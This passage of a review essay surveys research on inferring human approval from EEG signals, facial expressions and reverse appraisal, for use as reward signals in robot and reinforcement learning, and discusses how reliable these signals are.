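Even a clear response would have been hard to interpret as disagreement, because people can be surprised by a sentence about mouldy soup without disagreeing with it. The researchers chose the endings by how well they fitted the context, and participants rated how unexpected each one was.

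### Bad or unexpected?

In 2002, Holroyd and Coles proposed that the FRN reflects a signed prediction error, meaning that it distinguishes outcomes that are worse than expected from those that are better. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* describes this as still the common view. Rawls and colleagues explain how the fall in dopamine after a disappointing outcome could produce the FRN. Dopamine normally inhibits certain cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, so a drop lets them become more active and the voltage at the scalp becomes more negative. If this is right, the FRN indicates that an outcome was worse than the person expected, which is close to the information a robot needs.

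The main rival theory is that the response means "less than I expected", whether the thing expected was good or bad. In this theory, the brain computes a salience prediction error:

δₛ = |v| − E|v|

Here |v| is the outcome's salience, as in the food experiment, and E|v| is the salience the person expected. Suppose that someone has a 70% chance of winning 10 in one game and a 70% chance of losing 10 in another:

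| Outcome | Signed error | Unsigned error | Salience error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +3 | 3 | +3 |
| No win | −7 | 7 | −7 |
| Loss | −3 | 3 | +3 |
| No loss | +7 | 7 | −7 |

Losses can separate the signed error from the salience error, but wins alone cannot, just as liked foods alone could not separate value from salience. If the FRN follows the signed error, the voltage should be more negative when people lose. If it follows the salience error, the voltage should be more negative when they escape a loss.

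In *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, Huang and Yu (2014) ran this test on 15 people. A pie chart showed a 70% or 30% chance of winning or losing money, and then the outcome appeared. When people could win, the voltage was 1.1 microvolts more negative if they won nothing than if they won money. When they could lose, it was 2.4 microvolts more negative if they lost nothing than if they lost money, even though losing nothing was the better outcome.

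Huang and Yu also describe a 2013 experiment by Talmi and colleagues that used physical pain. The voltage was more negative when people unexpectedly escaped the pain than when they unexpectedly received it. A machine that treated the FRN as a sign of displeasure would infer from both experiments that people prefer losing money and being hurt.

Huang and Yu's results do not fit the salience theory perfectly either. A rare win is a larger positive salience error than a common one, so it should make the voltage less negative. But rare outcomes made the voltage more negative overall, and Huang and Yu found no reliable sign that this depended on whether the win or loss happened. Surprise itself seems to have had a separate effect.

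Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, offer less direct support. They used brain scans rather than EEG, so they did not measure the FRN. People predicted whether they would receive money or an electric shock, then found out. Activity in several regions, including one that processes visual information, followed the salience error for both money and shocks, and no region followed the signed error. But they found no salience error in the anterior cingulate cortex, where the FRN probably starts, so the scans do not settle what the FRN means.

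The standard theory also has difficulty explaining responses to neutral feedback. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* notes that an FRN appears after good, bad and neutral feedback, and Huang and Yu cite two studies in which neutral feedback produced as large an FRN as bad feedback. Neutral feedback may count as bad news for a gambler who hoped to win, but that does not explain why escaping a loss should produce a larger response than suffering one.

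### Replies from the standard theory

The best evidence that the response involves more than surprise comes from experiments that hold surprise constant. In Rawls and colleagues' button-pressing task, a miss was equally unlikely whether or not anything was at stake. When nothing was at stake, the FRN did not differ between misses and successes, so an unexpected failure alone did not produce the effect. The researchers also had people press quickly to avoid losing points or money, and they interpret their results as favouring the signed error. Their participants had to earn the good outcome, whereas Huang and Yu's only watched what happened to them, which may partly explain why the two groups reached different conclusions.

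ErrPs also occur when errors are common. *Errare machinale est* describes experiments in which the machine was wrong 40% or 50% of the time. The responses were smaller than usual but otherwise similar. At 50%, errors and correct actions are equally frequent, so subtracting the average response to one from the average response to the other should remove any effect of rarity. Rarity alone therefore cannot explain the response, though people may still have expected the machine to be right.

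Other experiments find both effects. In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement*, the FRN was larger after "wrong" than after "correct", and after unexpected feedback than after expected feedback. The first effect was stronger. *The feedback related negativity encodes both social rejection and explicit social expectancy* reports a similar result for social acceptance and rejection. Rejection produced an FRN. A wrong prediction also produced one, but only when people had stated the prediction explicitly. When they had said only whether they liked the other person, a mismatch with the feedback had no such effect.

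A 2015 meta-analysis by Sambrook and Goslin also supports this. They remeasured the published brain waves because researchers had measured the FRN inconsistently. The FRN changed with both the size and the likelihood of rewards, as a signed error should. But they also found effects of unsigned error across much of the wave.

The FRN may seem to reflect both value and surprise because several brain responses overlap. Many researchers now think that unexpected events of all kinds make the voltage more negative, and that rewards add a positive wave, the reward positivity, which partly cancels this. Bad news would then look more negative than good news because it lacks the positive wave, without any separate response to badness. This does not explain Huang and Yu's result, though, since escaping a loss ought to count as a reward.

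The signal is therefore probably a mixture of surprise and disapproval, in proportions that seem to depend on the task. If every wrong action during calibration is also unexpected, a classifier that detects only surprise will score as highly as one that detects disapproval. The two will differ later, when the robot does something unexpectedly good, as the coffee robot did for customers used to its failures.

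Researchers could check for this by including pleasant surprises in the calibration. For example, the arm might occasionally put away a cup that the person had meant to put away later. If the classifier reported an error, it would be responding to surprise. None of the robot experiments described here included such a test.

### A minus sign for drivers

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, trained a simulated car on the P3, or P300, a brain response that does not require anyone to make a mistake. This is the positive wave used in the concealed information test. It also appears when something unexpected happens, and it can grow with the effort a task requires.

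The researchers recruited 32 people but excluded 12 because of motion sickness or too little engagement. The remaining 20 wore a virtual-reality headset and drove with a steering wheel and pedals, following a car that braked without warning every few seconds. The drivers had to brake in some sessions, while in others an AI handled the speed and they only steered. The P3 was larger when they had to brake, though the car in front did the same thing in both cases.

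A neural network then learned to predict from images of the road whether a moment would produce a strong or a weak P3. It was right 82% of the time. Once trained, it could supply a signal without anyone wearing an EEG cap, much as McDuff and Kapoor's network predicted a driver's pulse. The prediction became part of the car's reward:

R = βp + r

Here p is the predicted probability of a strong P3, and β is its weight, which the researchers set to −1. The term r contains the ordinary driving rewards, including a penalty of 100 for a collision, a small penalty for standing still and a reward for keeping a good distance.

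They tested the car on sudden braking and on left turns across traffic, in different simulated towns from those used for training. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions:

| Training method | Sudden braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without brain signals | 16 | 45 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 55 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning with people's explicit preferences | 66 | 49 |
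| Reinforcement learning with predicted P3 | 79 | 57 |

The improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning on sudden braking is large, but the advantage over explicit preferences is much less certain. Zhuang and colleagues trained each version five times. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across those runs, the 13-point advantage over explicit preferences on sudden braking has a standard error of about 22 points. The explicit preferences also came from only three people, who compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips in about ten hours.

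Zhuang and colleagues chose the minus sign to penalise situations that are mentally demanding or seem difficult. This is a sensible choice for a car following another car that keeps braking, but it did not come from the brain recordings. Suppose the network predicts a strong P3 with a probability of 0.9 when the car is too close to the one in front, and 0.2 when it keeps its distance. With β at −1, these predictions contribute −0.9 and −0.2, so the car does better by staying back. With β at +1, they contribute +0.9 and +0.2, so the car does better by tailgating, even though the recordings are the same. The network's predictions would be right 82% of the time with either sign.

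The recordings give some reason for caution about treating a strong P3 as bad. Drivers showed a larger P3 when they were responding to the emergency themselves, as a good driver should. A driver who failed to notice the brake lights might show a weak P3 and then crash.

The right sign would also depend on the situation, as with the thrill-seeker's pulse, since a passenger who unexpectedly sees the sea around a bend may show a large P3 too.

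## Facial expression: reading approval and disapproval

Researchers who trained cars on a driver's pulse or brain activity had to decide themselves whether a strong reaction was good or bad. Facial expressions seem to make that decision unnecessary, because people tend to smile at what they like and frown at what they dislike. Cameras are also cheaper and less awkward than EEG caps. But facial expressions are useful as a reward signal only if they show approval fairly reliably, and the evidence on that is mixed.

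### From muscles to rewards

Face-reading software often starts with facial action units, which are numbered movements such as lowering the eyebrows (unit 4) and pulling up the corners of the mouth (unit 12). The units describe how the face moved but not why. Engineers can turn them into a reward either by identifying an emotion and assigning it a number by hand, or by training a model to predict the reward directly from the movements.

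Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, assigned the numbers by hand. A person watched a small robot car explore a maze while a classifier sorted the person's expressions into eight categories. The car received +1 for a happy face and −1 for an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one. Neutral and surprised faces were on neither list, which makes sense for surprise, since it can be pleasant or unpleasant. At each step the car chose the action a with the highest value of

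α₁Q(s, a) + α₂H(s, a)

where s is the car's situation, Q estimates the reward it will eventually get from the maze, and H estimates the person's reaction. The weight α₂ shrank slightly after every step, so faces guided the car's early exploration and gradually lost their influence.

The classifier mistook positive expressions for negative ones, or the reverse, about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze. As with ErrPs, random errors tend to average out over many attempts. The 15% includes only mistakes in recognising an expression, so if a person smiled at a joke while the car drove into a wall, reading the smile as positive would count as correct.

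In simulated mazes, adding feedback directly to the reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but not when it usually came a step or two late. Arakawa and colleagues' method handled delays better, partly because it applied each piece of feedback to several recent moves.

The alternative is a reaction mapping, a trained function that converts recorded reactions into estimates of reward without labeling an emotion. If people frown in concentration when a robot is doing well, a reaction mapping can learn that from examples, whereas a rule that frowns mean disapproval will always misclassify those frowns.

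### EMPATHIC: learning a hidden reward

The most thorough attempt to build a reaction mapping from faces is EMPATHIC, the system that Cui and colleagues introduced in 2020. They first defined the problem it was meant to solve, which they call learning from implicit human feedback. It consists of

(S, A, T, R_H, X, Ξ, d₀, γ)

Most of this is standard in reinforcement learning. S is the set of situations, A is the set of actions, T gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, d₀ gives the probability of starting in each situation, and γ discounts later rewards. The unusual part is R_H, the reward function of the person watching, which the robot does not know. Instead, the robot receives observations from a set X, such as video of the person's face. Ξ gives the probability of each observation x:

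Ξ = P(x | what the robot has done, R_H)

The robot must maximize reward under R_H, so it has to infer R_H from x. The model assumes that R_H is constant over time, but the person's reactions can still change, for instance because they have come to expect less of the robot.

Training a mapping requires examples where researchers know both the reaction and the reward. Since they cannot look up anyone's R_H, Cui and colleagues paid people in a way that should have made it match a reward function the researchers had written. Participants watched a simulated bus, the Robotaxi, drive around an 8-by-8 grid. It scored +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car, with each point worth a dollar to the participant. Participants started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions, and gained or lost chips according to its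 score. They exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card at the end.

The 17 participants were mostly computer science students. They drove the bus before watching it, so that they would understand the task. To avoid deliberate signals, the researchers told them only that they were recording reactions for research. The researchers designed the bus to drive badly. After each pickup or collision, it chose at random whether to go for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and it sometimes switched targets on the way, which the researchers hoped would provoke stronger reactions.

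Software extracted action units and head movements from the videos, including how fast the head was nodding or shaking. A neural network then received 13 consecutive summaries of these features, starting at the moment of each event, and estimated how likely the event was to be worth each of three values: +6, −1 or −5. The network received no information about what the bus had hit, which made the task harder but let the researchers use the same network with a different robot.

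They trained the network to minimise

L = −log p(correct reward) − 2 log p(correct sign) + e

The second term penalises mistaking a good event for a bad one more heavily than confusing the two kinds of collision. The last term, e, is the network's error in predicting the gestures, such as smiles, frowns and nods, that two of the researchers had marked in the video. This side task helped the network learn from a small amount of data.

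A single expression is weak evidence, so EMPATHIC combines many of them. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object. The system starts by treating all six rankings as equally likely, then updates after each event with Bayes' rule:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Here m is a ranking, q is the event and x is the reaction. Suppose that the bus picks up a passenger, and from the person's face the network gives a probability of 0.5 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5. The system multiplies the probability of each ranking by the figure for the reward that the ranking gives to passengers, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the same thing happens three times, it becomes fairly confident that passengers are good:

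| Reward for a passenger | Before any event | After one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 33% | 50% | 78% |
| −1 | 33% | 30% | 17% |
| −5 | 33% | 20% | 5% |

### How well EMPATHIC worked

Before training the network, Cui and colleagues tested whether people could do the same job. Six of the researchers watched one session from each participant, with coloured squares hiding what the objects were, and tried to rank the objects by watching the participant's face. The researchers scored the rankings with Kendall's τ:

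τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and guessing averages 0. Five of the six judges scored above 0, but only one by a statistically reliable margin. That judge averaged 0.57, which means ordering about 78% of pairs correctly. The average for all six was 0.21, or about 60% of pairs. So the faces contained information about the rewards, but most of the judges struggled to use it, even though they had designed the experiment.

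The network also did reliably better than guessing on sessions kept out of its training. These sessions came from the same 17 people, so they did not show whether it would work on a stranger. It tended to fail on the participants whom the human judges had found difficult.

The live test used ten new people. The system began by favouring no ranking of the objects, updated the probability of each ranking from the person's face, and drove the bus toward whichever object currently seemed best. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus earned more than a bus driving at random. In seven, the ranking rated most probable at the end led to the best behaviour, but the system gave such a ranking a high probability in only three. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the participants were unpaid friends of the researchers and had not driven the bus beforehand. They therefore had less reason to care how it did,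 which makes the result more impressive. However, driving at random is a low standard, and ten short sessions are a small sample.

Finally, Cui and colleagues applied the network to a robot arm that was supposed to put only aluminium cans in a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants watched it make seven of eight possible movements. The network, trained only on reactions to the bus, gave each moment a positivity score, and the researchers averaged these scores over each movement and then over its viewers. The resulting ranking had a τ of 0.70 with the true one. The three highest-scoring movements all involved cans, though another can came sixth, behind a box and a bottle. This is good evidence that some reactions carry over from one task to another. But the result depended on averaging over a group of people whose faces the network had been trained on, and a household robot usually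 has only one owner to watch.

The bus experiment also made the problem easier by using only moments when something had happened. The network had to identify which of three rewards a face was responding to, but didn't have to detect whether the face was responding to the bus at all. When the researchers trained networks to make predictions at every step, such as whether each move was the best available or how far it fell short of the best, the networks did no better on new data than always predicting the average.

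### What the payment assumes away

Inferring what someone values from their facial expression normally requires working out what they believe and want. In the bus experiment, the researchers already knew both. Participants knew how much each event was worth and had an obvious reason to want the bus to make money. They also sat in a room with little else to react to. The results therefore show that a face can reveal something about how a person judges an event when researchers have fixed most of the other causes of the reaction. At home, a robot's owner wants many things at once, and nobody has specified how much each is worth.

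Paying people does not guarantee that they want what the researchers assume. A student who finds crashes funny might grin at one that costs $5, and the training data will then label that grin −5, because the labels record changes in earnings, which may not match how the student felt. Even a perfect mapping from expressions to labels would show only how much the student wanted the money during the session, which reveals little about the student's lasting values.

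### Expressions made on purpose

Some of the clearest results come from people who knew that a machine was learning from their faces. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had one well-trained user teach a simulated hand which grip to use for each object. They asked the user to be as expressive as possible. The user showed disapproval by pressing a button, which gave the hand a reward of −5. From the button presses, the system learned which eyebrow and mouth positions tended to come before a penalty.

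When every object was new, the user needed an average of 137 button presses over 15 attempts with the face-reading system, compared with 624 for a system that used only the button. The face-reading system had learned to switch from grip to grip until the user gave it an approving look. That look was explicit feedback, much like a second button. The comparison also favoured the face-reading system because the button-only system identified objects individually and so could not apply what it had learned to new ones. The button-only system worked better when there were only two grips to choose from.

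Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much such instructions matter. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used two keys to train a character in a version of Super Mario, and 498 provided usable data. The researchers told about half of these that the character would also learn from their happy and sad faces, though in fact it learned only from the keys. Some people also saw a leaderboard comparing them with the friends or relatives training characters in the same room. Later, a neural network watched two seconds of video around each key press and predicted which key the person had pressed:

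| What people were told | Without leaderboard | With leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Use the keys | 66% | 73% |
| Use the keys and your face | 70% | 78% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, and the people in the test weren't in the network's training data, so these are respectable results for video from a busy museum. People moved their faces more when they knew their faces would count, and more still when they were competing, which probably explains the differences in accuracy. But even the people given no instructions about their faces were deliberately judging the character during each clip, so accuracy may be lower than 66% for someone who is only watching.

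Li and colleagues then replayed the training with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. With faces from the most expressive group, the character reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the actual key presses (counting each only as good or bad). With faces from the other groups, it did little better than with random feedback. The key presses still determined when a face was read, so the replay avoided the problem of telling a reaction from an idle smile.

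Deliberate expressions may be the most practical use of a camera, since nodding is quicker than pressing a button when both hands are busy. They also make a system easier to steer, and Cui and colleagues list faked reactions among the risks of their approach.

### Learning from smiles

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used people's facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches of animals and objects. In a pilot test, seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Ratings correlated positively with expressions that the software labelled contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The researchers used these results to decide which expressions counted as good, instead of assuming it.

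The researchers then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches. The drawing program produces each sketch from a list of 128 numbers, so one network learned to predict viewers' expressions from the numbers, and another learned to change the numbers to make the predicted expressions more positive. New viewers looked more amused and less sad when they saw the resulting sketches. Another 79 people chose between sketches from the new and old versions, and they preferred the new version in 2,843 of 4,613 choices (62%). Each person made dozens of choices, so the margin is less certain than the large total suggests. This is still some of the best evidence that facial expressions can be used to improve a system, because the researchers also asked people directly which sketches they preferred.

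In the same recordings, a smile did not always mean that someone liked a sketch. People smiled at the idea of a machine drawing pictures and at their own faces on the webcam, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. People also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen. The new version drew cats with larger, smiling faces, which people may like better, but they may also have been returning the cats' smiles.

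In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) assumed from the start that smiles are good. They filmed five people driving a simulated car around a maze for about 11 minutes each, and trained a network to predict from the driver's view how likely the driver was to smile. A second network had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. At each step, the car added the predicted smile for each direction, multiplied by 6, to the second network's preference for that direction. The researchers compared this with a version that used predictions of the driver's pulse, as in McDuff and Kapoor's earlier work. Each version drove for 2,000 seconds in total and restarted somewhere else after each crash:

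| Steering method | Average time before a crash | Average area covered | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 53 seconds | 727 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 88 seconds | 953 m² | 23 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 80 seconds | 1,059 m² | 27 |

Predicted smiles helped the car go further before crashing. But the researchers did not try to explain why drivers smiled where they did, and the car may have benefited simply because drivers smiled more on open stretches. The result shows that the predictions were useful for exploring, but the drivers may have smiled for reasons unrelated to their goals.

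Cui and colleagues' data give reason to doubt the assumption that a smile means something good. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures they recorded but were not strongly related to either good or bad events. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, usually by about a second and a half. The researchers direct this criticism at all four earlier projects that had used people's faces to train machines to do a task, but it applies mainly to Arakawa's and Zadok's. The museum network and the simulated hand learned what faces meant from key or button presses, so neither had to assume that a smile was good.

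### Do faces show approval?

In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for psychology's long-standing assumption that particular expressions reveal particular emotions. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of the same emotion vary greatly between cultures, situations and individuals, and that similar expressions can go with different emotions. This is consistent with the results from the bus and the sketches, where faces carried some information but were far from reliable.

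Jaques and colleagues cite research by Hoque and Picard, who found that people often smile when they are frustrated. A robot that took those smiles as encouragement would repeat whatever had caused the frustration. Software can also mistake concentration for a negative emotion. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software often labelled people's faces "sad" or "disgusted" when they were trying to understand a question or think of an answer. A tutor that avoided causing such expressions might stop asking hard questions.

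Crivelli and Fridlund, whom Cui and colleagues cite, go further and argue that people use facial expressions to influence others. On this view, a smile might invite someone to carry on, or reassure them that no harm was done, whatever the person smiling feels. The study of older adults offers some support, since software detected a smile at the start of 21 conversations with a robot and 22 with a person, before either had done much to earn approval. If smiles are partly greetings and reassurances, how much someone smiles will depend on who else is there and whether that person treats the robot as company.

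Research by Dailey and colleagues suggests that people from different cultures may interpret the same expression differently. The people who label faces for a training set could therefore disagree with the person in the video about what an expression means.

People's faces may also show nothing. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, 40 people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, they pressed a button to report whether the robot had made a mistake. A model analysing their facial expressions could not predict these reports, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of model scored 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused, so this kind of model can recognise confusion when people show it.

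Human observers did little better. Seventeen people watched 20 silent clips from the conversations and were right 56% of the time, although answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. The researchers conclude that people in the conversations often noticed a mistake without showing it. The button may have made visible reactions less common, because people who can report a problem have less need to frown. Customers visibly reacted to all but one of the coffee robot's errors, but they were waiting for a drink, whereas little depended on the recipes.

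Other recent work with robots has also had trouble with faces:

- *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) describes filming people as a robot led them along. The researchers discarded the facial data because people looked down and the lighting varied, so the software kept mislabelling them.
- Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Interview Stress*, put 28 people through a mock job interview with a robot. Measurements from their faces agreed with what they reported feeling 67.9% of the time. Faces looked tenser when the robot gave active nonverbal responses as people spoke, even though such responses are usually a sign of interest.

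### One person, one setting

The best reply to these objections is that a reaction mapping needs only a stable relationship between one person's facial expressions and that person's approval, in the setting where the robot will work. If an owner always purses their lips when the robot is too slow, the robot can learn this even if nobody else does it. Cui and colleagues expect mappings trained for particular people or tasks to work better than general ones, and the simulated hand learned from a single user this way.

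Research on bystanders, the people who happen to see a robot fail, offers some evidence for this. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) introduced webcam recordings of people reacting to failures and a model that detects such reactions. In *Why the face?* (2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues showed people 30 short videos: ten of a robot failing, ten of a person failing and ten with no failure. Two small infrared cameras on a neckband filmed each viewer's chin and cheeks from below, and software reconstructed the whole face from the images.

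With data from 25 viewers, a model trained on other people classified whether a new viewer was reacting to a failure with 65.8% accuracy. This is a small improvement on always answering "no failure", since about 58% of the recorded frames came from videos without a failure. A model trained on 5% of a viewer's own data was 84.7% accurate on the rest of that viewer's data.

This result seems to strongly support personal mappings, but it probably overstates how well they would work. The researchers chose the 5% at random from the whole recording, so the model could be trained on one moment of a viewer's reaction to a video and tested on the next. It may have partly learned how each viewer looked during each video. It would be better to train the model on some videos and test it on others, since a household robot will mostly make mistakes its owner has not seen.

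Learning a personal mapping of what someone's face means also requires some events for which their opinion is already known. This information came from a button for the simulated hand and from payments for the bus. An owner would have to supply something similar, and perhaps supply it again as their reactions changed. The facial reactions of people looking at sketches changed within a single session.

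Even then, if the owner smiles both when pleased and when exasperated, the mapping can separate the two only if the smiles differ in some way, perhaps in their timing. A mapping trained while the owner is alone may also fail when guests arrive, because the owner might smile politely when the robot spills the soup.

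## Working back from a reaction to beliefs and desires

A guest at that dinner could probably tell that the owner was annoyed despite the polite smile, because guests know that hosts do not want soup on the tablecloth and tend to hide their annoyance. People often interpret reactions this way, by combining what they see with what they know about the situation. Psychologists have studied how well people do this, and some have written the reasoning as formulas that a machine could follow.

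### Appraisal theory

In appraisal theory, emotions depend on how people appraise events, not just on the events themselves. An appraisal includes whether the event helps the person's goals, whether they expected it, who was responsible, whether it was fair, and how much control they had. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) describe anger as a response to the appraisal that someone else has unfairly blocked one's goals. A person who broke their own favourite cup would be more likely to feel regret, though the loss is the same as if someone else had broken it.

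Even two dimensions can produce four different emotions. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, derive these from the theory:

| | Had control over the outcome | Had no control |
|---|---|---|
| Got what they wanted | Joyful | Grateful |
| Did not get it | Frustrated | Disappointed |

These links are only tendencies. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 6,000 real events that people had rated on 25 appraisal dimensions. A classifier given these ratings picked the emotion the person had reported, out of 14 options, 51% of the time, which is far better than guessing.

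### Reverse appraisal

Ong and colleagues write reverse appraisal, the step back from an emotion to beliefs and desires, as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) · P(b, d)

Here b stands for the person's beliefs, d for their desires, e for the emotion and o for the outcome. The first term on the right is how likely the emotion would be if the person had those beliefs and desires. The second is how likely those beliefs and desires were before anyone saw the reaction.

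Suppose the household robot has dropped a cup and doesn't know whether the owner cares about the cup or whether they expected it to fall. It considers all four combinations equally likely. The owner has an 80% chance of flinching if the fall was unexpected and a 10% chance if it was expected, whether or not they care about the cup. If the owner flinches, the probability that the fall was unexpected rises from 50% to 89%. The probability that they care stays at 50%, because an owner who cares is as likely to flinch as one who does not.

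Now suppose the robot works for someone more excitable, who sometimes starts even at things they expect. This owner starts and then frowns:

| State of the owner | Chance before | Probability of a start and a frown | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares, did not expect the fall | 25% | 0.6 | 63% |
| Does not care, did not expect it | 25% | 0.1 | 11% |
| Cares, expected it | 25% | 0.2 | 21% |
| Does not care, expected it | 25% | 0.05 | 5% |

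The two rows in which the owner cares add up to 84%. The frown raises the probability that the owner cares, because this owner frowns much more often over things they care about.

The answer also depends on what we assume before seeing the reaction. If the owner cares about only one cup in ten, seeing the same startle and frown raises the probability that they care about this one to just 37%.

A camera records an expression, not an emotion, so Ong and colleagues also give a version for an observed expression x:

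P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) · Σ P(x | e) · P(e | b, d, o)

The sum includes every emotion that could have produced the expression. Suppose a broken cup upsets 90% of owners who care about it and 20% of those who do not, and that half of owners care. An observer who knew that an owner was upset could be 82% sure that they cared. If people frown 80% of the time when upset and 10% of the time otherwise, an observer who sees only a frown can be 75% sure. If they frown 40% of the time when upset and 30% otherwise, the figure falls to 55%. Facial expressions are often unreliable, so 55% is probably closer to what a robot could expect from one frown.

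People seem to use reverse appraisal in everyday interactions. Ong and colleagues describe an experiment by de Melo and colleagues, in which people played a game where each player could cooperate or act selfishly. After both had cooperated, some players saw their partner smile and others saw their partner frown. Players took the smile as a sign that the partner wanted to cooperate and the frown as a sign that the partner was competitive, and adjusted their later choices accordingly.

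### What people infer about a stranger

*Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested how much people can infer about someone's beliefs and desires when they know neither. Participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Grace may want John to live or to die, and may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned whether John had survived, saw a photograph of Grace's face as she heard the news, and rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was.

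The researchers made the faces with morphing software. Grace looked pleased if she had got the outcome she wanted and unhappy if she had not, with some surprise blended in if she had been wrong about the flight. Participants could tell what she wanted, but usually not what she had believed. They rated the correct combination of belief and desire above the other three in only two of the eight versions of the story, and in both Grace got exactly what she wanted and expected. Even these successes may have been partly luck, because when Grace wanted John dead, thought he was safe and then learned that he had died, participants tended to conclude that she had expected his death.

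When participants in the next experiment also saw Grace's face before she knew the outcome, they rated the correct combination highest in all eight versions. If Grace looked happy beforehand and unhappy afterwards, they inferred that she had expected a different outcome. A household robot could use the same cue if it filmed its owner before an accident as well as after. An owner who looked relaxed as the arm reached for the cup, and frowned when the cup broke, had probably trusted the robot and wanted the cup intact.

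Oddly, the blended surprise helped little, though it should have shown directly that Grace was wrong. A separate group recognized the surprise in the photographs about as well as other emotions. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may have taken it as a sign of stronger pleasure or displeasure. The researchers repeated the experiment with unblended faces, and participants rated the correct combination highest in 11 of 12 versions, including three in which Grace's final expression showed only surprise. In the exception, Grace wanted John dead, thought he was safe, and looked surprised when he died. Participants leaned towards the correct belief but could not tell what she had wanted.

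In the last two experiments, Grace finds white powder in a chemical factory and puts it in John's coffee, believing it to be either sugar or poison. When this action fit her beliefs and desires, participants correctly inferred both from a single expression. When it did not, they tended to attribute to her a belief that would explain the action. For example, in one version Grace wanted John to live but put the powder in his coffee even though she thought it was poison. She looked pleased and surprised when he survived, and participants concluded that she had thought it was sugar. Seeing her earlier expression as well helped them rate the correct combination of belief and desire highest in only one of the four versions where the action did not fit.

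The assumption that people act sensibly on their beliefs and desires helps observers only when it is true. Wu and colleagues mention coercion, addiction and compulsion as cases where it fails. A robot that relied on it could be misled by a smoker who lights a cigarette and then looks miserable. It might conclude that she had expected to enjoy the cigarette, when she had known she would regret it.

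### How well the formula fitted

Wu and colleagues compared these judgments with a longer version of the formula:

P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) · P(R₀ | B, D, A) · P(A | B, D) · P(B, D)

B and D are Grace's belief and desire, A is her action, O is the outcome, and R₀ and R₁ are her expressions before and after she learns the outcome. The researchers dropped any term that did not apply, such as the action in the plane story. They had other participants estimate each term on the right-hand side, for example by rating how likely Grace was to put the powder in the coffee if she thought it was poison and wanted John to live. They then multiplied these estimates to predict what the main participants would infer.

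The predictions correlated with people's inferences at 0.95 or higher in every experiment that used photographs, and at 0.91 when a professional actor filmed his own reactions to the powder story. Simpler models generally did worse. A version that ignored Grace's expressions correlated at between 0.09 and 0.53. A version that ignored her action reached 0.84 and 0.89 in the two powder experiments, though the 0.89 was not reliably lower than the full formula's result. The researchers trained another model to link features of the events and faces directly to people's answers, without any theory of how minds work. Its correlation was typically 0.58 on versions of the story left out of its training, compared with 0.96 for the full formula.

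These results are impressive, but they show only that people's inferences from reactions to mental states are consistent with the reactions other people expect. If everyone shared the same mistaken idea of how a disappointed person looks, the formula would fit just as well. Grace is fictional, and the correct answers were the beliefs and desires the researchers had in mind when they made her face, so the experiments do not show how often people would be right about a real person.

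### How children learn to do it

Children learn to infer desires years before beliefs. Wu and colleagues cite research in which 18-month-olds, but not 14-month-olds, could tell from an adult's expressions that the adult liked a food the child did not. Even at 4 or 5, children may understand that Red Riding Hood thinks her grandmother is in the bed, yet still say that the girl is scared.

*Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017) tested 122 children with an average age of 5. When a character's expression stayed positive or negative, the children could tell what the character wanted but not consistently what the character believed. When the expression changed from one to the other, older children could infer both, but younger children could not. Adults inferred both in every case.

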